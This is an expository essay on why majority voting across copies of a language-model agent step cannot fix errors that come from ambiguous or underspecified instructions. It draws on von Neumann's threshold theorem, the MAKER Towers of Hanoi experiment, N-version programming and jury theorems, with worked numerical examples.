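# Ambiguous Instructions and Missing Right Answers: Why Redundancy Does Not Make Agent Steps Reliable

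## What threshold theorems assume about a right answer

A language-model agent is a computer system that carries out a task by calling a language model many times in succession. At each call, the model receives a description of the task and the work so far, then produces a text or an action, such as a search query, an edit to a file, or a paragraph of a report. The output of one call usually becomes part of the input to the next. An agent step is one call and its output.

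Because later steps build on earlier ones, a small error rate per step can become a large one for the whole task. If each step succeeds independently with probability a, all m steps succeed with probability a^m. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, a hundred steps about 37% of the time, and a thousand steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

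Computer engineers have long addressed this kind of problem with redundancy, in which several copies of a part do the same job and the majority decides. A threshold theorem is a proof that if each part errs less often than some fixed rate, redundancy can make the whole machine as reliable as its designer wants. According to the online mathematics reference nLab (*error threshold theorem*, 2025), people now rarely discuss such theorems for ordinary computers because virtually error-free digital machines are common, but hopes for large quantum computers still depend on them. Since 2025 several research groups have applied the same reasoning to agents.

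The reasoning behind threshold theorems requires a reference output for each part, against which the part's actual output can be judged right or wrong. A logic gate always has one, but an agent step may not, because the instruction is ambiguous, omits something the model needs to know, or allows several different outputs that would satisfy the person who gave it. Whether redundancy still helps in those cases depends on what the theorems assume.

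### Von Neumann's construction

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated a computing machine as a network of simple components, which he called organs. The text comes from lectures he gave at Caltech that January and was published in 1956. Each organ has some input lines and one output line, and every line is either on or off. The input combinations that switch the output on define the organ. An organ therefore has exactly one correct output for any combination of inputs, even before faults are considered.

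A fault occurs when an organ departs from its list, which happens with probability ε. Von Neumann assumed that faults occur independently of the state of the network and of faults elsewhere, though he acknowledged that it would be more realistic to assume that malfunctions depend on one another. He then asked whether a designer who is given such organs and the function the machine should perform can build a network whose final output is wrong no more often than some target rate.

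An organ that feeds its output back into itself can store one bit, but without redundancy the stored bit becomes unreliable. If the organ errs in 1% of cycles, the chance that it still holds the right bit after a hundred cycles is about 57%. Over more cycles the chance falls towards 50%, at which point the memory's content is unrelated to the bit originally stored.

Now suppose that three copies of a component receive the same input, that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a voter passes on whatever at least two of them produce. The vote comes out wrong if exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways and has a total probability of 3e²(1 − e), or if all three err, which has probability e³. The sum is

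3e² − 2e³

At an error rate of 5%, this comes to 0.725%. With five copies, at least three of which must err to spoil the vote, it is 0.116%. The figures below, calculated from the formulas above, show that the effect on a task of a hundred dependent steps is considerable. They assume that the voter never fails.

| Error rate of one copy | Vote of three wrong | Vote of five wrong | 100 steps all right, one copy | 100 steps all right, three copies | 100 steps all right, five copies |
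|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 48% | 89% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.003% | 6% | 42% |

In von Neumann's version, the voter is also an organ that fails with probability ε, so the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³). If ε is below 1/6, repeated voting brings the error rate to a stable low level. For example, organs that fail 8% of the time give a network that is wrong about 10% of the time. If ε is above 1/6, the error rate approaches 50% however good the inputs were. His full proof, which also covers organs that compute, requires ε below 0.73% and roughly triples the number of organs for each extra layer of the network. He called that increase impractical.

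He therefore replaced each line with a bundle of N lines carrying the same message, and placed restoring organs along the way. A restoring organ takes a bundle in which most lines agree and brings it closer to unanimity. If ε is small enough, large enough bundles make the error rate of the whole machine as small as one likes. A restoring organ always favours the existing majority, because it has no other information about which state is right.

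### Independence and agreement

The formula 3e² − 2e³ rests on two conditions, which von Neumann stated and which this section calls independence and agreement. The errors on the three lines must be independent, and when the network functions properly, the three lines should "always be in the same state of excitation", all on or all off.

The familiar worry is that errors may not be independent, since copies of one model may share its weaknesses. Voting removes noise errors, which vary from one sample to the next, but does much less about mistakes that most copies make together. It matters just as much that the lines would agree in a network without faults. Suppose the three lines err independently, each 5% of the time, and that without faults two of them would be on and one off. The majority should be on, but it comes out off if one of the two on-lines fails while the third line is right,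 or if both on-lines fail. These cases add up to 9.3%, so a vote that should have cut the error rate to 0.7% has nearly doubled it, even though the errors are independent. For lines that do not meet both conditions, von Neumann could offer only an upper bound, the sum of the error rates of the three lines and of the organ itself, and that bound grows with every layer. He concluded that the chance of controlling errors depended on maintaining the favourable conditions throughout the network.

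He guaranteed agreement through the design of the network. The designer copies a whole section of the network, feeds the same information to every copy, and takes a vote on each output. Because the circuits and their inputs are identical, the outputs can differ only if a circuit has malfunctioned. Language models lack this guarantee because they sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so two copies with the same prompt can produce different outputs even when neither has malfunctioned. Whether correctly working copies agree depends on the instruction and the kind of work it calls for.

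In the example with two lines on and one off, each line has a right state, even if its neighbour's is different. An agent step without a reference output has no right state, so it is unclear what value to use for e.

### A million agent steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, found a task in which agent steps meet the agreement condition and are close enough to independent. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models that had to write out the whole solution solved the puzzle with up to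 five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

MAKER assigns each move to a separate agent step. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and must return the next move and the resulting position. The system samples answers for each move until one has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k.

To analyse this rule, Meyerson and colleagues took an unfavourable case, in which a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. The result is a classic of probability theory, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Take any run of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead, and swap every vote in it. The new run ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is that of the original multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever the length of the run. The correct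 answer therefore wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, so a million-step run would contain about one error on average. With k raised to 4, the run has about a 99% chance of containing no errors. As long as p exceeds one half, the margin k that a task requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method can handle such long runs without excessive computation.

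The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, for the full run. It had by far the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they tried, and a margin of k = 3 was enough for a 95% chance of a flawless run. They also had the system discard any answer that exceeded 750 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) or broke the required format, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning in early trials. MAKER then completed all the moves without error.

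Most of the errors were of the kind that voting removes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers to that step that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model treated the last disk listed as the top one on one peg and the first disk listed as the top one on another, so the mistake did not come from a consistent reading of the notation. Both answers moved disk 13 but recorded its new position differently, so the system counted their votes separately.

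Each step in the experiment had one right answer because Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt. The puzzle's rules alone permit three moves in almost every position, and a player who takes a roundabout route can still finish. Under the prompted strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model must move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The position, the previous move and the strategy together determine the next move. According to the paper, models produce this strategy most often when the prompt contains none, which implies that they sometimes produce others. Two answers counted as the same vote only if they matched exactly. Because the researchers knew the correct answer to every step, they could estimate p in advance from a sample of steps and choose the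 model and k accordingly.

In the paper's informal statement, the method works if steps are small enough that a correct solution is likely to appear in sampling and no incorrect solution is more likely. This is somewhat weaker than requiring p to exceed one half, because when there are many different wrong answers, the correct one only has to be more likely than each of them. The condition still assumes that every solution is either correct or incorrect, and exact matching adds the assumption that all correct solutions look the same. This second assumption also limits how much work one step can contain. At 99% accuracy per move, a model that has to produce a hundred moves in one answer gets the whole sequence right only 37% of the time, and by the paper's calculation, cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per step.

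The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code solve the Towers of Hanoi, but they wanted a test of whether reliability can scale. That seems fair, but it limits what the experiment can support. They tested only execution, in which a model follows a plan, and not insight, in which it comes up with ideas, plans and strategies. They think insight steps are more open-ended and may carry an uncertainty that no amount of sampling removes. They leave extending the method to such steps for future work, which would have to handle answers that match inexactly and mistakes in the matching itself.

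A system that multiplies large numbers was a first attempt at handling steps with more than one acceptable answer. One group of model calls proposes ways to split the problem and another votes on which to use, so the proposals need not be identical. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit factors and about 95% of those with six-digit factors. Although the problems could be split in different ways, each still had only one correct product.

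### Two results from 2026

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for business tasks such as checking invoices, routing support requests and analysing contracts. The system splits a task into small actions, runs each action several times on different models, groups answers with similar meanings and picks an answer from the largest group. This relaxes MAKER's exact matching, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. The method still requires a right answer, because the paper defines an action as one whose input uniquely determines the correct output. The analysis also assumes that runs err independently, that each has less than a 50% chance of error, and that runs that err do not converge on the same wrong answer.

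On these assumptions five copies with an error rate of 5% produce a wrong result about 0.11% of the time, in line with the table above. The headline figure is 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 copies, the standard that manufacturers know as Six Sigma. An appendix explains that the error figures follow directly from the binomial formula, the general form of the majority calculation. They are therefore best read as consequences of the assumptions, and they do not amount to separate evidence that the assumptions hold for invoices and contracts. (For 13 copies on every action the formula in fact gives about one error per million.)

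Patel and colleagues report that in testing, voting failed only when a task was ambiguous or called for specialist knowledge that none of the models had. Such failures can be hard to notice. In one case, five copies split three to two over whether a security problem in a support request was "Critical" or "High", and four more copies brought the count to six to three for "Critical". The vote settled which label the system would use, but whether that label was right depends on how the company defines its severity levels, and extra copies do not supply that definition. The paper lists subjective and open-ended tasks among those the design suits less well.

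*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) takes its mathematics from error-correcting codes, which protect data against loss in transmission. It describes a task as a set of linked claims, each true or false, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". Some agents assess single claims, and others check groups of claims together. If a group check passes, every claim in the group is true. If it fails and all but one of the claims are already known to be true, the remaining claim must be false. Agents exchange these conclusions over several rounds. The main theorem predicts what fraction of the claims will remain unresolved as the network becomes very large. Coding theorists call this calculation density evolution, and the paper uses it to derive a threshold for recovery.

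In this model, the only possible failures are that an agent abstains, a checker returns no verdict, or a message gets lost. Any conclusion that arrives is assumed to be correct, so the theory does not cover confident wrong answers. It also excludes failures that several agents share. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik acknowledge these limits and define a claim as correct if it meets the standard that the system's own checker applies. Their example is a program that passes a fixed set of tests but is still wrong.

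## Three ways an agent step can lack a single right answer

A logic gate computes a function, so its inputs alone determine its right output. An agent step's inputs are the instruction and whatever text or data the model has received so far. But its right output also depends on what the person who gave the instruction wants, which the inputs do not always show.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, define a task in a way that makes the contrast exact. They begin with the set M of all possible outputs, for example all programs or all images. A constraint c is a test that gives 1 if an output passes and 0 if it fails. The instruction states some constraints explicitly (C_exp), and the user expects others to hold without stating them (C_imp). The acceptable outputs are those that pass every test:

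A = {y in M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp or C_imp}

An output that breaks an unstated constraint counts as a failure, just as if it broke an explicit one. A reading is one definite interpretation of an instruction, including its unstated constraints, so each reading r has its own set of acceptable outputs, A(r). A gate has one reading and one acceptable output, whereas an agent step can have several readings, each of which may have many acceptable outputs.

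### The top ten customers

An instruction is ambiguous when it supports two or more readings that call for different outputs. Suppose an employee of a wholesale company types "List the top ten customers" to an agent that can search the company's order records. "Top" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders. If a hotel chain has placed two orders totaling $100,000 and a café has placed 200 orders totaling $8,000, the hotel chain ranks far above the café by revenue but far below it by number of orders.

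Underspecification occurs when an instruction omits information needed to determine the intended output. For example, the employee might type "List the customers who qualify for the loyalty discount" without having told the agent the rule for the discount.

"Write a short note thanking our largest customer" is a case of plural correctness, in which several outputs would satisfy the person who gave the instruction. One step can combine these cases. Even if the employee makes clear that "top" means by revenue, the agent could present the ten names as a table or a numbered list, and the employee may be happy with either.

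The line between ambiguity and underspecification is not sharp. Philosophers of language reserve the word "ambiguous" for expressions with several distinct meanings, such as "bat". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a speaker with three sisters who plans to visit "one of my sisters" has spoken clearly but left out a detail. By that test, "top" probably has one meaning, highest in some ranking, and the instruction leaves out which ranking. Yet *ROSE* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring database queries, includes "Which product is the top seller this quarter?" among its examples of ambiguity, with units sold and revenue as the two interpretations. For redundant copies, the practical test is whether someone could list the possible readings from the instruction alone. "Top ten customers" counts as ambiguity because its readings are easy to list and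 each leads to a complete answer, whereas nobody could list the possible discount rules.

Underspecification and plural correctness can occur with the same wording. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made complete instructions incomplete by removing details. One task was to format a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells. With the colour deleted, the instruction says only to change the background colour of those cells. If the user has no preference, many colours are acceptable, which is plural correctness. If the user needs sky blue to match other spreadsheets, the instruction is underspecified. Wagner and colleagues call the first case "indifferent" underspecification, where the speaker accepts any of the outcomes, and the second "pragmatic" underspecification, where the speaker has preferences that the listener must infer.

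Ambiguity differs from plural correctness in a similar way. An employee who meant revenue by "top seller" would reject a list ranked by number of orders, even though a colleague might have wanted that list. The guidance in *ROSE* accepts either interpretation as long as the answer states which one it uses. This seems a fair way to score a system, and stating the interpretation helps a user notice a mismatch, but a user who wanted the other ranking still does not have it.

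### Telling these cases apart from inability

Inability means that the inputs determine a right answer and the model misses it. The model that lost track of which disk was on top in the Towers of Hanoi made this kind of error. With an ambiguous instruction, by contrast, a model may return the wrong list even though it could easily have produced the right one.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, designed a test that separates the two. They studied models that turn questions into SQL, the standard database query language. Each test has three requests that differ in a single choice. One request leaves the choice open, and the other two each specify one interpretation. If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one interpretation for the open request, it was able to compute the other.

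One of Xu and colleagues' open requests is for the "average rental price per day" of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. Dividing the average price by the average number of days instead gives $6/4, or $1.50. All four models they tried returned the average of the daily prices. Two of the responses included a note that there was a choice, and only one of those also included the alternative.

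Across 204 such tests, the models returned both interpretations of the open request in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute both. When a model missed an interpretation, it could compute it on request in 72% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. The rest may reflect real inability. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and offer alternatives. Ordinary users seldom give such instructions, so they may see alternatives less often. But the researchers generated the requests instead of collecting them from users, although they took the types of choice from questions that had caused failures on existing benchmarks.

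The same check works for the customer list. Someone could ask the agent for the ten customers with the highest revenue, and separately for the ten with the most orders. If it gets both right, a wrong list in response to "top ten" comes from how it interpreted the phrase.

Pu and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing tasks that models could already handle with complete instructions. For two of their three sources of tasks, every reference model had to succeed at least once in three attempts. The third source, a simulated software company called TheAgentCompany, was so difficult that they accepted tasks on which models passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average. For four of the 13 tasks they kept, no reference model succeeded even with complete instructions, so failures on the incomplete versions are harder to attribute to missing information.

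### Sample share and user share

For each reading of an ambiguous instruction, the sample share is the fraction of model samples that adopt it, and the user share is the fraction of people giving the instruction who mean it. In the customer list example, suppose, for illustration, that 60% of users mean revenue and 40% mean number of orders, while 95% of model samples rank by revenue.

The sample share depends on the model, its prompt and its sampling settings, so anyone with access to the model can estimate it by running the same prompt many times. Estimating the user share requires evidence about what a group of people meant. Running the model another thousand times would make the estimate of the 95% sample share more precise but would provide no information about the 60% user share.

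The two shares can differ widely because a model's samples need not match how often people intend each reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that language models often implicitly commit to one interpretation of an ambiguous request. All four models answered the same reading of the film question, which suggests that several models can share a preference, though a single example cannot show how common this is.

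If nothing in the prompt indicates which reading a user means, the figures in the example give the following chance that one sample matches the user's reading:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%

The average hides a large difference between users. Those who mean revenue get their reading 95% of the time, while those who mean number of orders get theirs 5% of the time. Making the sample share equal to the user share would reduce this difference but would not raise the average. A model that ranked by revenue in 60% of samples would match the user's reading only 52% of the time (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40), while one that always ranked by revenue would match it 60% of the time.

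User share also varies between groups. Xu and colleagues examined BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks that pair questions about databases with reference queries. In some questions, several rows tie for first place and the question does not say how to treat ties. The reference queries that the benchmarks' own authors wrote for these questions return one row, while those for questions that Spider imported from two older datasets usually return all the tied rows. Overall, the reference queries for 12.3% of such questions return every tied row. A reference query may reflect a group's habits as well as its intentions, and benchmark authors are not typical users, but the split shows that people who write similar questions can follow different conventions. A sales department and a warehouse could likewise have very different user shares for "top ten customers".

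Some researchers ask a model to estimate the user share. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, includes a prompt that lists interpretations and instructs the model to give each a probability, taking into account how likely someone would be to intend it. The model's guess about people may be good, but only data from users can confirm that. Whatever leads the model to favour revenue in 95% of its samples may also affect its guess.

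### What an instruction can leave out

Pu and colleagues distinguish semantic ambiguity from underspecification. A semantically ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but potentially complete answer. An underspecified request lacks information the agent must obtain to solve the task. They focus on underspecification, and identified four kinds of missing information by examining how agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany.

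| Kind | What is unclear | Example | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." | A summary of what, for whom and how long? |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or methods to apply | "Book a reasonable flight." | What is the budget? |
| Input | Which data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where is it? |
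| Context | Background knowledge needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and by email or chat? |

Their table also lists "List top customers" as an example of a missing constraint, where "top" could mean by revenue or by count. Under their general definitions, it looks more like semantic ambiguity, since either ranking gives a complete answer. These labels overlap because the four kinds describe what the information is about, while ambiguity and underspecification describe how the instruction falls short.

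*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps these two questions separate. It has ambiguous and incomplete versions of the same tasks for each of three subjects: goal, context and constraint. In one task, the complete instruction asks for a line count of a file. The ambiguous-goal version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the missing-goal version names the file without saying what to produce. In another task, a sales report, the complete instruction names the authoritative data source. The ambiguous-context version refers only to the available sources, and the missing-context version gives no guidance on sources. "Constraint" is narrower here than in Pu and colleagues' scheme. It covers permitted actions, access and approval rules, and what the agent must preserve.

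Wording alone does not show whether a missing detail matters. In one payroll task, Pu and colleagues deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The altered version still tells the agent to create a spreadsheet with a column headed "Total Earnings", so a careful reader could guess most of what was missing. They therefore ran agents several times on each altered instruction and sorted the instructions by outcome. An instruction is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some succeed but the results vary, and "benign" if the agents always recover the missing information. Of 233 altered instructions from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign.

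The other 18 had become new tasks. For example, an instruction to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes an instruction to find all users once the age range is removed. Agents can carry it out perfectly and agree on the result, and nothing in the wording suggests that anything is missing. Pu and colleagues could recognise such cases because they had the original instructions, which an agent in ordinary use does not have.

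### Faults in specifications

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They call a program correct if it meets its specification, which describes what the program should do. A program that sorts invoices by date is therefore incorrect if its specification requires sorting by amount, but the specification itself may be wrong.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its specification, which describes that function. A system can fail by departing from its specification, or by following a specification that did not adequately describe the function. Faults in a specification include omissions, misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typing mistakes. People may recognise such a fault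 only from its consequences, and the paper acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

The Advanced Automation System was meant to replace ageing air traffic control systems in the United States. Its original specification allowed no more than three seconds of complete outage per year, but a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. A system that was down for one minute a year would therefore have met the new standard but not the original one.

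For an agent step, the instruction is the specification, and what the user wants is the function. A list of the ten customers with the most orders complies with "List the top ten customers", but it isn't what an employee who meant revenue wanted. Ambiguity and underspecification are therefore faults in the instruction, while inability is a failure to follow an adequate instruction. Plural correctness involves no fault, because the user is content with any acceptable output. Von Neumann's analysis took the machine's function as given, so it did not have to deal with faulty specifications. Extra copies of an agent step all receive the same instruction, including any fault in it.

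The distinction also explains how researchers can score agents on incomplete instructions. Huang and colleagues judge every version of a task by the original intention, including requirements they removed from the instruction, so a reference output exists, but only the researchers have the information needed to determine it.

### Hard cases

The definitions work best when one person gives the instruction and already knows what they want. But a manager might ask for the top ten customers before a meeting without having thought about how to rank them. Wagner and colleagues use the term "latent preferences" for cases like this, where the speaker has no conscious preference at first and discovers one by reacting to results. If the manager would be content with either list, this is plural correctness. If the manager would see a list by revenue and realise that it leaves out the most loyal customers,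 the instruction was underspecified, but the missing information was a decision the manager had not yet made. Asking "revenue or orders?" might prompt them to make it. This manager belongs to neither the 60% nor the 40% in the example. The formal definition does not fit the case well either, because it counts only constraints that the user already intends.

Delegation is slightly different. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment", meaning to put a new version of the software into use. The manager has no view on many of the details and will adopt the engineer's judgment, but would not accept just any choice. Several outputs are acceptable, and which ones are acceptable depends partly on professional standards that the manager may not be able to state.

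Two stakeholders may want different things. Suppose a sales director and a warehouse manager jointly request the list, but the director wants customers ranked by revenue and the warehouse manager wants them ranked by number of orders. If the agent may return only one list of ten names and the two rankings differ, no output can satisfy both, because none belongs to both acceptable sets. This is the opposite of plural correctness, since no answer is right rather than several. It is also not ambiguity in the usual sense, since everyone's meaning may be clear. An agent that may return two lists can satisfy both people, but many decisions do not allow this. If the company can invite only ten customers to an event, someone has to choose the ranking.

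The closest category in the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues is the "inconsistent failure", in which users perceive a failure differently and some may perceive correct service. But that category assumes a single intended function, and the director and the warehouse manager disagree about what the function should be. Asking one of them would show what that person prefers but would not settle the disagreement.

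Finally, an instruction may leave out something that the agent could find by inspecting its environment. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a software task underspecified when it lacks information an expert would need to solve it. The paper separates information about how the program should behave from information about which files to change, and notes that an agent can recover file locations from the code. Pu and colleagues make a similar allowance with a "guessability" score. It is 0 for something the agent must be told, such as the name of an output file, 0.5 for something it might discover, such as an input file it could find by listing a folder's contents, and 1 for something obvious.

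If an agent could have looked up a missing detail but didn't, it has made an ordinary error, which should not be excused by calling the instruction underspecified. The right output for a single step may be the search itself. If the folder's contents are not yet in the prompt, the next step should list them, and other copies of the agent can check or outvote a step that invents a file name instead.

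Whether a gap counts as underspecification therefore depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as on the wording. In the customer example, the agent cannot tell from the order records what "top" means, but the company's shared drive might contain last quarter's customer report, ranked by revenue. That report would be good evidence that "top" means highest revenue, but only an agent with access to the drive could use it. Even then, the employee may want a different ranking this time.

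## Why more copies do not correct a shared misreading

Suppose the wholesale company runs the customer-list step five times and uses whichever list most copies return. The vote will usually remove noise errors, such as a total that one copy added up wrongly. But if most copies rank customers by revenue when the employee meant number of orders, the vote returns the wrong list. This is a shared misreading, in which most or all copies misread the instruction in the same way.

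The argument that voting cannot correct a shared misreading has three premises:

1. Every copy receives the same words.
2. Those words lead more copies to one reading than to any other.
3. Voting selects the reading that the most copies adopt.

Adding copies makes the system more likely to return the reading the copies favour. The vote doesn't take the employee's intention into account, so extra copies help only if the employee intended that reading.

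### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers met a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program from one specification and a majority vote decides each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this method improves reliability when some inputs are harder than others.

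They treat each version as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might have written. For any input x, θ(x) is the share of that population that gives a wrong output. With an odd number N of versions, the vote fails if at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them fail. Because the versions are drawn independently, the probability of this on input x is

Σ C(N, j) θ(x)^j (1 − θ(x))^(N − j), summed from j = m to N

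where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j versions out of N. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives the failure probability of the whole system. For three versions, the expression reduces to the familiar 3θ² − 2θ³, but θ now varies from one input to the next.

Voting helps on an input only if θ(x) is below one half. At exactly one half it changes nothing, and above one half it does harm. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of five 68%. As N grows, the failure probability of the whole system approaches

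(share of inputs with θ above ½) + ½ × (share of inputs with θ equal to ½)

Voting can still improve a system's overall reliability if such inputs are rare. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting improves average reliability if θ never exceeds one half, but it can also help when this condition does not hold. In one of their examples, the failure probability is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added, though it stays below that of a single version.

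Eckhardt and Lee also show that versions fail independently, on average over the choice of versions, only if θ is the same for practically all inputs. In another example, programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it takes 17. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so these figures come from distributions they thought plausible.

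In an agent step, samples replace program versions, and the input must include what the user means as well as the prompt. If 95% of samples rank customers by revenue, then θ, the probability that a sample is wrong, is 5% for an employee who means revenue and 95% for one who means number of orders.

### Jurors who see the same evidence

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the probability that a jury's majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided its members vote independently and are each right more than half the time. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors in a courtroom usually see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, additional jurors will see the same misleading evidence.

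In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. Jurors vote independently once the evidence is fixed, and each has a better than even chance of reaching the verdict that an ideal observer would reach. The ideal observer interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth, so the evidence can mislead even this observer. Let p(1) be the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and p(0) the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. As the number of jurors grows,

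P(majority votes guilty, given guilt) → p(1)

P(majority votes not guilty, given innocence) → p(0)

A large jury therefore corrects for individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence but cannot improve the evidence. Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier models in which some jurors follow an opinion leader. In those models, as long as votes are not too highly correlated, the probability that the majority is right still approaches certainty as the jury grows, but more slowly. When jurors share the same evidence, that probability approaches a lower limit.

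For an agent step, the user's meaning corresponds to the truth and the prompt to the evidence. "List the top ten customers" is the same prompt whether the employee wants them ranked by revenue or by number of orders. If it suggests ranking by revenue, a large majority of copies will do so, which is right for every employee who means revenue and wrong for every employee who means number of orders.

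The votes also say little about how confident anyone should be in the result. If r is the probability of guilt before the vote, then after a unanimous guilty verdict from an ever larger jury the probability of guilt approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r) × ((1 − p(0))/p(1)))

If r is 50% and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, the formula gives 90%. If a court requires 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction. For the customer list, r is 60%, the share of employees who mean revenue. The prompt points to revenue whatever the employee meant, so p(1) is 1, p(0) is 0 and the formula gives 60%. The probability that this employee meant revenue is still 60% after a thousand identical lists.

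The theorem is optimistic when applied to agents because it assumes that each juror tends towards the best interpretation of the evidence. A model might instead favour a reading that few users intend. If 95% of samples ranked by number of orders, voting would almost always select that reading, and the success rate would be close to 40%, the share of employees who mean it. According to Spiekermann in *Jury theorems*, the classical theorem's claim that huge groups are infallible is incorrect in almost all real applications once its premises are revised.

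### Three worked cases

The first case is the customer list, with the same illustrative figures as before. Each copy independently samples a reading and carries it out correctly.

| Copies | Success for users who mean revenue | Success for users who mean orders | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 59.98% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

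Voting raises the overall success rate by at most one percentage point. Employees who mean "number of orders" had a one in twenty chance of getting a correct answer from a single copy, and voting eliminates that chance.

In the second case, only 30% of samples take the reading that a particular user intends, and the other 70% share a different one. The system uses first-to-ahead-by-k voting, the rule from the million-step experiment. Meyerson and colleagues state their formula for cases where the correct answer has a probability above one half, but the argument from swapping votes works for any probability. With k = 3, the intended reading wins with probability

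0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³) = 0.027 / 0.370 = 7.3%

A single sample would have succeeded 30% of the time. A margin of two reduces this to 16%, and a margin of five to 1.4%, so the margin that protects best against noise errors does the most damage here. The vote also wouldn't look unusual, because it would end after about six samples on average, while the million-step system needed 18 for one step that it got right.

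This result depends on the other 70% agreeing with one another. If they were spread evenly over seven readings, the intended reading would be the most common and voting would favour it.

The third case is a task of 100 steps. Each step has a 5% rate of noise errors and, separately, a 1% chance that every copy misreads it. The task fails if any step is wrong, and misreadings at different steps are independent. A run with one copy per step succeeds with probability (0.95 × 0.99)^100, or about 0.2%. If voting removed every noise error, the probability would rise to 0.99^100, or about 37%.

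| Copies per step | Success with noise errors only | Success with noise errors and shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 48% | 18% |
| 5 | 89% | 33% |
| 7 | 98% | 36% |
| Very many | 100% | 37% |

Voting among five copies makes success about 150 times as likely in this case. But an engineer who measured only the average error rate of a step, about 6%, and assumed independent errors would expect five copies to finish the task 82% of the time, when the actual rate is 33%. After five copies, reducing misreadings helps far more than adding copies. Halving the misreading rate to 0.5% would raise the success rate with five copies to 54%. The ceiling would also be higher if misreadings clustered, for instance because one ambiguous phrase governed several steps, since more tasks would then have no misreadings.

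### Rewording the prompt

Designers can give each copy a differently worded prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing to avoid errors caused by a particular wording. It could help if a model misunderstands a phrase most people would find clear.

Paraphrasing is less useful for an ambiguous phrase, because whoever writes the paraphrase has only the original words to go on. "List our ten leading customers" still leaves the model to choose how to rank them. "List the ten customers with the highest revenue" specifies a ranking, but it may be the wrong one. Software engineers ran a comparable risk when they gave each team its own specification. This can reduce the faults that teams share, but Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, warns that the specifications may not be equivalent.

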